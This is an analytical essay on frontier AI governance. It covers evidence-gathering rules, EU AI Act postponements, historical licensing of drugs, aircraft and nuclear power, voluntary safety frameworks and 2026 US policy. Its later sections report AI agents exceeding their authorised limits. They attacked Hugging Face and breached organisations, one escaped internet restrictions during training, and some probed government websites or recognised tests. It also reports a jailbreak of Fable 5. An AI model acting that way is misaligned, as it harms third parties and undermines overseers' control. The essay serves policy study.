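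Casper and colleagues conclude that whether poor understanding of AI justifies waiting depends on the type of rule. It can be a legitimate reason to postpone "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But they think it is a reason to immediately adopt "process" rules, which govern how developers work. They list 15 policies that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier systems, internal and outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one of these, a government institute to study AI.

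*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, says that governments could greatly help research by getting frontier developers to report more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says that California's disclosure law is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy.

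Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' tactics for delaying regulation. They note that one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, 5 of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to examine such calls carefully, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

This criticism overstates the gap between the two camps. The 17 authors ask for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules. They disagree about intermediate duties, such as compulsory risk assessments by outsiders, which restrict no product but can be expensive.

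### What evidence-gathering rules cost

Critics of evidence-gathering rules worry that the paperwork will burden developers and that the information collected will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that these rules are much less burdensome than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps. They add that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how democratic decisions are supposed to work.

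This reply is convincing for simple duties and for the largest companies. A law that accidentally makes a few extra companies register does little harm. But an outside risk assessment that OpenAI can easily afford may be a serious expense for a smaller developer. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers. That could encourage good practice, but it could also push developers to copy the largest companies, whose methods may not be the best.

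Reporting rules can become entrenched too. Many proposals apply only above a set amount of computing power or spending, which Casper and colleagues concede can be a poor proxy for risk. Once an agency has organised its forms and staff around such a threshold, officials may be reluctant to change it.

In the earlier formula, a reporting duty has a low e because it prevents little harm directly, but it can make the next rule better. If being stuck with a wrong rule costs $10 billion, reports that cut the chance of a mistake from 50% to 40% are worth $1 billion. If companies submit vague reports that nobody checks, the chance of a mistake hardly changes and the money spent on them is wasted. Even good reports may be of little help in estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened.

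Governments therefore need people who can interpret what companies send them. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* starts from the same dilemma of acting too early or too late, and argues that governments should build this kind of capacity now. Trained staff remain useful whichever rules a legislature chooses, so hiring them rules out few later options.

### The European Union's postponed duties

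The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and left much of the technical detail for later. The Act imposes duties on AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, law enforcement and running critical infrastructure. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They depend on how an organisation uses AI, and most do not concern frontier models as such, so the case is better evidence about the timing of laws than about frontier safety tests.

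The Act relies on harmonised standards, which two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Companies don't have to use the standards, but those that don't must work out for themselves what the Act's general requirements mean in practice. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

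The standards were running late, and in October 2025, less than ten months before the duties were due to start in August 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and that the standards should be available by the last quarter of 2026. This faster timetable still missed the August deadline, and the Commission had yet to review the results. At a committee meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

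Progress has been slow partly because European standards bodies work by consensus. The new measures cut the number of stages before publication, and the law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of serious unintended consequences. Agent Liability EU, a website about legal responsibility for AI, says official guidance was also late and member states had too few bodies able to assess high-risk systems. If so, finishing the standards would not have been enough to make the system ready.

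The Commission, which had proposed the Act, also proposed the delay. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes its plan to tie the start date to the standards. Once the Commission confirmed that standards, common specifications or its own guidelines were available, companies would have 6 months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 months for systems built into products. The duties would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively at the latest, even if the standards were not ready.

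The plan itself created uncertainty. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* pointed out that if negotiations ran past August 2026, the original duties would take effect and companies might break rules that legislators were about to postpone. The technology news site AlgeriaTech reports that the Council, which represents national governments, wanted fixed dates and that the relevant European Parliament committees came to agree. The final law made the plan's two latest dates the actual start dates. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

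Under the Commission's plan, the duties would have started when the standards were ready, so anyone on a drafting committee who wanted a later start would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that reason, but the new dates could also arrive before usable standards do.

It is harder to say whether the mandate sped up the standards. The exceptional measures were a response to the Act's timetable, so the law clearly changed how the standards bodies worked. But nobody knows how long the standards would have taken without the mandate, and they were not ready by the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says work on the standards is continuing despite the postponement.

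Supporters of waiting can fairly say that the EU set duties before companies had the documents they needed to comply efficiently. The high-risk duties have also prevented little harm so far, because they do not yet apply. In the formula, a rule passed early has no advantage if its e stays close to zero throughout the delay.

But the case also weakens the argument about lock-in, because the EU changed its timetable before the duties took effect. The amendment is only modest evidence that the EU could correct a mistake in the requirements themselves, since moving a date is easier than rewriting a requirement that companies have already spent money to meet.

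The delay will have some lasting effects. AlgeriaTech reports that systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Developers of stand-alone systems therefore have 16 more months to put products on the market under that exemption.

The EU also gave national governments until 2 August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, according to the law firm VdA. A sandbox lets a company test a product under official supervision, much like the limited trials that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. Regulators could have used the sandboxes to learn how high-risk systems behave while the standards bodies finished their work, but governments now have longer to set them up.

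## What drugs, aircraft and nuclear power show

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI before they took effect, so its experience shows little about what happens when officials must grant or refuse permission without good tests. The United States has much longer experience in three other industries. Congress introduced federal approval for aircraft in 1926, for new medicines in 1938 and for private nuclear reactors in 1954. In each case, officials began work without measurements that regulators now treat as basic.

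### Medicines

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, which its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and gave the agency at most 180 days to refuse.

Officials read reports of animal tests and of doctors' experience with patients, but had no agreed method for judging this evidence. A British study of streptomycin against tuberculosis, which many historians regard as the first modern randomised trial of a medicine, appeared only in 1948. But simple animal tests could detect a poisonous solvent, so the 1938 law was useful against the kind of disaster that had prompted it.

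In 1962 Congress required proof that a drug works, removed the time limit on FDA review, and let the agency change or stop trials on people. By then researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade, so the new requirement was closer to the state of the science than the earlier safety requirement had been. Even so, the law required only "adequate and well-controlled investigations", a phrase the FDA did not define in detail until 1970. Officials made this general duty more exact as trial methods improved.

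The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe deformities in babies, mostly in Europe. Peltzman (1973) notes in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that the FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the existing law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. The FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the harm became known, and an article published by the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the agency might well have approved it in the end, given its methods at the time. Two drug researchers quoted in the article think that even the 1962 rules would not have kept it out.

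If they are right, the FDA's tests would have missed the drug's harm, but its power to delay approval protected Americans anyway. The delay helped only because Europeans were already taking the drug and the evidence of harm came from them.

Peltzman, an economist, studied how the 1962 law affected the supply of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (medicines with a formula nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, some 25 more than companies introduced, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

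He then compared the benefits patients had lost by going without effective drugs with the money they had saved by not buying useless ones. The losses were much larger, and he estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

Peltzman's model rests on only 15 years of data, and drug introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model attributes that drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery, which never came. A comparison with Britain supports him. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The paper does not estimate the law's effects on safety, so its "tax" leaves out any injuries that better testing prevented.

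A Cato Institute essay on the politics of drug regulation describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to studies of this kind, and says there is no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves or rejects drugs too readily. Some critics are more confident. An article quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* says the 1962 law has led to "six decades of lost lives", but a count of missing drugs cannot establish that.

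*Peltzman Revisited* returns to the question with newer evidence and finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is a good argument for regulators to act quickly, but not for doing without tests, since the vaccine makers had run randomised trials on tens of thousands of people.

The fall in new drugs that Peltzman found came when trials of effectiveness were already workable. Better tests for AI may make licensing decisions more accurate without preventing a similar fall in new products.

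### Aircraft

The aviation industry asked for regulation. Its leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action, according to a short history by today's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012). The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) let the Secretary of Commerce rate aircraft for airworthiness, and gave makers about eight months before he could demand details of new designs as a condition of registration. The Act also covered pilots' licences and accident investigations, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the FAA's profile of the first official in charge.

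The first airworthiness requirements filled seven pages (General Aviation News, 2011). In one test, a fully loaded aircraft had to fly five figure-eights in a row around two markers 1,500 feet apart, at 1,000 feet, without rising or sinking more than 200 feet. A maker who wanted a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to one design, also had to submit drawings and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer. Inspectors checked that the aircraft matched the drawings before the flight tests.

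*The First Federal Aircraft Type Certificate* reports that the process changed within months. The government was short of money and staff, so in October 1927 it issued a handbook of minimum engineering standards to speed up approvals, which meant the detailed standards came after the first certificates. A maker could do without a type certificate, but then each aircraft had to go through the same analysis and tests individually.

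The rules did not visibly hold the industry back. FAA figures show 9 type certificates by the end of June 1927 and 287 by mid-January 1930. But Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in May 1927 had created great enthusiasm for flying, and nobody knows how many designs would have appeared without certification.

Engineers in 1927 could calculate the loads on a wing fairly well, but they understood much less about how metal weakens under repeated stress. That gap was still causing deaths in 1954, when two British Comet jets broke up in the air. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, and the metal cracked. Aircraft makers and regulators changed their practice as a result. Much of aviation's progress came from wreckage that experts could recover and study.

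Certification has also relied partly on the makers' word since the beginning. In 1927 a company swore an affidavit every quarter that its aircraft still matched the approved design. Later the government authorised selected company employees to approve technical work on its behalf, and by the 2010s Boeing had an organisation to do this. Delegation lets a regulator use the people who know a design best without hiring as many specialists as the industry does.

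The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of delegating safety work to manufacturers. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about the software. Congress had already tightened supervision of delegated work.

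The officials in this case lacked accurate information about the product. Immature science was not the problem, since engineers had known for decades how to analyse the failure of one sensor. A better test would not have helped if nobody had told the officials what to test.

### Nuclear power

Of the three industries, nuclear power began licensing with the least knowledge about its worst possible accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that until 1975 no method existed for estimating the overall risk of an ordinary power reactor. The AEC declared that a plant posed no "undue risk" without saying how much risk it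 was accepting.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission reviewed early reactors. Officials and a committee of outside experts judged each application separately because the technology was too new for universal standards. They assumed the worst probable conditions for any accident and required backup equipment. They preferred sites away from cities and relied on a strong containment building to hold in radioactive material if everything else failed. The chairman of the expert committee told Congress in 1956 that whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

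The AEC also required one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so a company could start construction while some safety questions remained open. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The expert committee reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The AEC approved construction anyway, by three votes to one, after its chairman had announced that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. It required the group to answer the safety questions before running the reactor.

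The plant, later known as Fermi 1, received an operating licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, although the accident did not harm the public. Staged permission protects people only if officials are willing to refuse at the second stage, when a company has already spent heavily. Congress responded to the dispute by making the committee's reports public and requiring hearings on reactor applications.

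Neither insurers nor the government had a reliable method for estimating the damage from a nuclear accident. Private companies would cover up to $60 million per reactor, and equipment makers threatened to stop work without more coverage. In 1957 the government agreed to cover another $500 million. The senator who chose that figure did so "rather arbitrarily", in Walker and Wellock's words.

Radiation limits were a more successful use of uncertain science. In 1934 an American expert committee recommended a maximum daily dose for radiation workers, based on fragmentary evidence. Experts had halved the limit by 1948 and lowered it again in the late 1950s. The AEC's rules set the limit for the public at a tenth of the workers' limit. A provisional limit with a wide margin gave companies a definite standard to meet, and officials could tighten it later. But officials could measure a dose of radiation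 accurately even when they were unsure how much harm it did, whereas with AI both the equivalent of a dose and the harm it does are uncertain.

In the late 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) approved reactors much larger than any with an operating record. The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey was ordered in 1963 and began operating in 1969. Between those dates the AEC issued 38 construction permits for reactors larger than Oyster Creek, while operating experience was still limited to plants less than half its size. A task force reported in 1967 that a melting core might break through the containment building of a large reactor. Safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

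Experiments in 1970 and 1971 tested emergency reactor cooling on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped through the simulated pipe break without reaching the core. The result cast doubt on the calculations engineers had used to predict how real cooling systems would work, although the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to prove that those systems would fail. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results quiet, even from Congress, and the controversy badly damaged its reputation. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

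By then the AEC had commissioned the first full estimate of reactor risk, WASH-1400. In 1972 one of its own advisers, Stephen Hanauer, wondered whether they dared attempt such a study yet, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The researchers traced the chains of equipment failures that could lead to a meltdown and calculated the probability of each. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the 1975 report presented very low probabilities with far more confidence than the data justified. Outside reviewers praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible", and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

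Two months later, half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. Regulators had worried mostly about breaks in large pipes, but WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as important dangers. The method was good at finding weaknesses before it could give a trustworthy estimate of total risk. The containment building held, although it had been designed mainly for other accidents.

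Regulators began to use risk studies much more after the accident. In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, including one that a plant should raise cancer deaths among people living nearby by no more than 0.1%. Officials had by then been licensing reactors for more than 30 years without stating what level of risk was acceptable. The NRC says the policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced later rules. *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* explains that in 1995 the agency decided to use risk estimates more widely, to complement the older rules about safety margins and backups.

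The estimates remained open to dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, pointed to two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. One was originally estimated to be 13 times as likely as the other to have an accident, but only twice as likely after recalculation. A review on the forum LessWrong of *Safe Enough?*, Wellock's history of nuclear risk assessment, is more favourable. The reviewer finds a record full of mistakes that gradually improved, largely because of better numbers.

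### What licensing did to the cost of reactors

Many critics blame licensing for making nuclear power expensive. Licensing did become slower. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's caseload grew by about 600% while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

It is much harder to say how far licensing raised costs. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in the United States and several other countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Their pro-nuclear research group, the Breakthrough Institute, concludes in *Not Dead Yet* that costs were fairly stable in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India, and that runaway costs were mainly an American problem. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object in *A reply to “Historical construction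 costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016) that the data exclude interest and that Lovering's team ignored problems with the French figures. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip answer in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics confused trends in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

Neither side isolates the effect of licensing. If costs really were stable abroad, licensing as such can't explain the American rise, because those countries licensed reactors too, but the American version might still have been unusually costly. The dataset also leaves out interest, which is one of the main ways slow licensing would raise costs, because a company that has borrowed money for a half-built plant pays interest for every month of delay.

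### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table shows how officials in each industry managed before they had better measurements.

| Industry | Start of federal approval | Knowledge that came later | What officials used in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 1938 | Results of randomised trials | Animal tests, doctors' reports, expert judgement, delay |
| Aircraft | 1926 | How metal weakens over many flights | Signed calculations, inspection, flight tests |
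| Nuclear power | 1954 | Estimates of the chance of a severe accident | Worst-case assumptions, backups, containment, remote sites, staged permission |

A licence can therefore come before a mature test, as it has in the past. Whether this would work for AI depends on whether these substitutes would work there.

All three industries had products that officials could identify, a condition Carpenter and Ezell consider important. A 1927 type certificate covered aircraft of "exact similarity", and the maker needed approval for changes. AI can fit this pattern when its purpose is narrow. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. A general-purpose model that keeps changing fits the pattern much less well. Some frontier models can also recognise when they are being tested, which aircraft and medicines cannot do.

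Learning from accidents, as aviation does, works only for smaller AI accidents, because a plane crash does far less damage than an engineered pandemic and usually leaves evidence. An AI regulator also cannot count on another country discovering a harm first, as happened with thalidomide, because developers often release a model in many countries at once. Small failures can still give warning of large ones. Before the Three Mile Island accident, similar malfunctions had occurred at other reactors, but nobody had collected the information and passed it on.

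The reactor boom of the 1960s is the closest match to frontier AI, because designs were advancing faster than experience and the worst accident had never happened. The most useful safeguards that made up for this lack of experience limited the damage whatever the cause. Containment worked at Three Mile Island even though regulators had neglected the sequence of errors behind the accident. Secure storage of model weights and restricted access can similarly reduce harm from abilities that testers missed. They are much less reliable than a reactor's containment if a capable model can look for a way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, or if someone publishes the weights.

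Engineering safety margins do not transfer well to AI. An engineer who is unsure of a load can use thicker steel and know that the structure will be stronger, but an AI developer that adds precautions before a model reaches a danger threshold cannot tell how much they improve safety.

The risks of mixing promotion with regulation don't depend on the technology, so the lesson should apply to AI. It doesn't hold in every case, since the officials who certified aircraft in 1926 also had a duty to foster air commerce. But in nuclear power, the same conflict led the Atomic Energy Commission to hide an unwelcome test result, and an AI agency that was also responsible for winning a technological race would face similar pressure.

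Sceptics can fairly reply that these three industries are a biased sample, because governments chose to license them, while personal computers and the early internet spread without anything similar. They could also argue that nuclear licensing failed, since it neither prevented a meltdown nor kept the public's trust, and American utilities ordered no new plants for years after 1978. Defenders would say that the containment required by officials kept the meltdown from becoming a public health disaster. The dispute over how much licensing cost and how much harm it prevented is unlikely to end, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the United States had built the same reactors without licences.

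## How far voluntary oversight has worked

Officials in medicine, aviation and nuclear power could refuse permission even before they had good tests. Britain and the United States have mostly relied on promises from frontier AI developers instead, and those promises can now be judged against more than two years of the developers' conduct.

One advantage of voluntary oversight is that a company can rewrite its safety policy in a week, while a legislature may take a year to amend a statute. Developers also know better than officials which tests are out of date and where a model's safeguards are weak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in the month before it released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, which a regulator probably could not have ordered in time.

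Cooperation can also give evaluators access that they might otherwise spend months seeking in court. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI, tests models under agreements with developers. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 with important cyber safeguards switched off. A developer that expected officials to use the results against it might hand over only what the law required.

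But these agreements give officials no power to act on what they learn, and NIST describes the product improvements that follow as "voluntary".

### What the Seoul commitments produced

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve did so. Six others, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, did not. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, never made the promise.

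Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

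They also calculated that a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54% overall, though its score would vary a good deal between the four parts of the assessment.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of every rival |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
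| Identification (finding the risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis (measuring risks and setting limits) | 17% | 39% |

Immature science probably explains part of the low scores for analysis, where even combining the best commitments would yield a score of only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. But immature science is a poor excuse for the low governance scores, because a company can appoint a senior risk officer or have internal auditors check its safety decisions without better safety tests. The median score for having a risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Governance depends least on safety tests, yet it is where voluntary commitments fell furthest short of what rivals had already managed.

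The grades have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues point out. They chose a benchmark that no AI company could be expected to meet yet, and they graded what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. A careful company with a short document would score badly. Other graders, who look at a wider range of evidence, rank the companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42, which came third, write its framework.

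Companies can also score well for promises they don't keep. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber attacks. The final version, published the following month, contained no such thresholds.

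### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first place was based on a May 2025 policy in which it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that the company had withdrawn the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

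There is a respectable argument for the change, since if a careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, less careful developers may build equally dangerous models. But the change exempts a company from pausing when the race is close, which is also when it has most reason to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies measuring their risks relative to competitors, and warned that standards across the industry could slip together. A law could solve this problem for the developers it covers, because none of them would lose ground to the others by obeying it.

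The episode also shows a drawback of being able to adapt quickly. Anthropic could withdraw its best-known commitment without asking anyone, just as it could add a safeguard.

### Pauses in 2026

Companies held back models in 2026, sometimes at considerable expense and without an order from a regulator. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a group of key partners, so that they could secure important software before attackers had a similar model (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). By 2 June it had added another 150 organisations (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic limited access because of its test results, before anyone had reported harm from the model.

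Most of the later pauses followed an accident:

- After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations, halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
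- On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got round restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, Press Trust of India (2026) reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

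OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify as a success or failure of voluntary oversight. The company had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI held the model back before release, as supporters of voluntary oversight hope companies will. But it had just spent a summer dealing with agents that exceeded their limits, and it is unclear whether it would have made the same choice before that, in May.

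These cases show that companies in a race will sometimes stop voluntarily. Anthropic paused some of its work only months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company's conduct can be better than its written policy as well as worse. The cases are weaker evidence that companies will stop in time. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly came after a model had broken into someone else's systems, and waiting for an accident is tolerable only if the first one is small. OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after it restarted its largest training run, so the first pause had not solved the problem.

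The companies also decided for themselves how long to stop. OpenAI said it would resume after the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and no outsider had to agree. But the companies were under some government pressure, as officials had forced a leading developer to take two models offline by July.

### The order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June 2026. More than a week earlier, he had cancelled a stricter version that he said could have hurt American competitiveness. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for access to models 90 days before release. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, David Sacks, a White House adviser and former AI czar, secured a shorter period and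 a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified benchmarks of their cyber abilities. The order does not set up equivalent benchmarks for biological weapons.

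The order's disclaimer of compulsory licensing protects developers less than it seems to. The disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export control law without contradicting the order.

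### Fable 5 goes offline

Commerce did so ten days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the department sent Anthropic a private letter on 12 June requiring US permission before any foreign national, wherever they lived, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

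The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Officials feared that it would give ordinary users the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

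According to Anthropic's later account of the Amazon report, the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but CIO Dive reported that a coalition of leading security experts made the same argument.

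The government gives a different account. Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls were imposed, according to the headline of a Tom's Hardware report cited in the blog post *Fable 5 is back* (2026). Anthropic's published accounts mention no such refusal. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter to Anthropic, he cited its pledge to deter and address security risks and its agreement to work with the government on standards for future models.

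During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic accepted this to prevent misuse that it considered minor. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the Commerce Department's own evaluators thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when the department restricted it.

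Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and it had agreed. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

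### An unpublished framework and a public accord

On 4 August the White House showed companies the testing framework that the June order called for. It did not publish the document or let attendees scan or photograph it, so companies have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

Sources told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that the framework includes a review of up to 30 days, during which a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean".

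The framework excludes open models, which spares their developers a review. But Nolan reports that some in the industry worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Many companies with less advanced systems were also likely to fall outside the framework, and those not invited to the meeting did not know what it contained.

In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. A better reason for keeping the benchmarks secret is that developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, but this does not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or how a company can challenge it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports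 that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, a coalition letter on the website of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the President to publish the framework.

The White House accord of 29 September was a one-page public document that Trump signed with senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that those controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the process.

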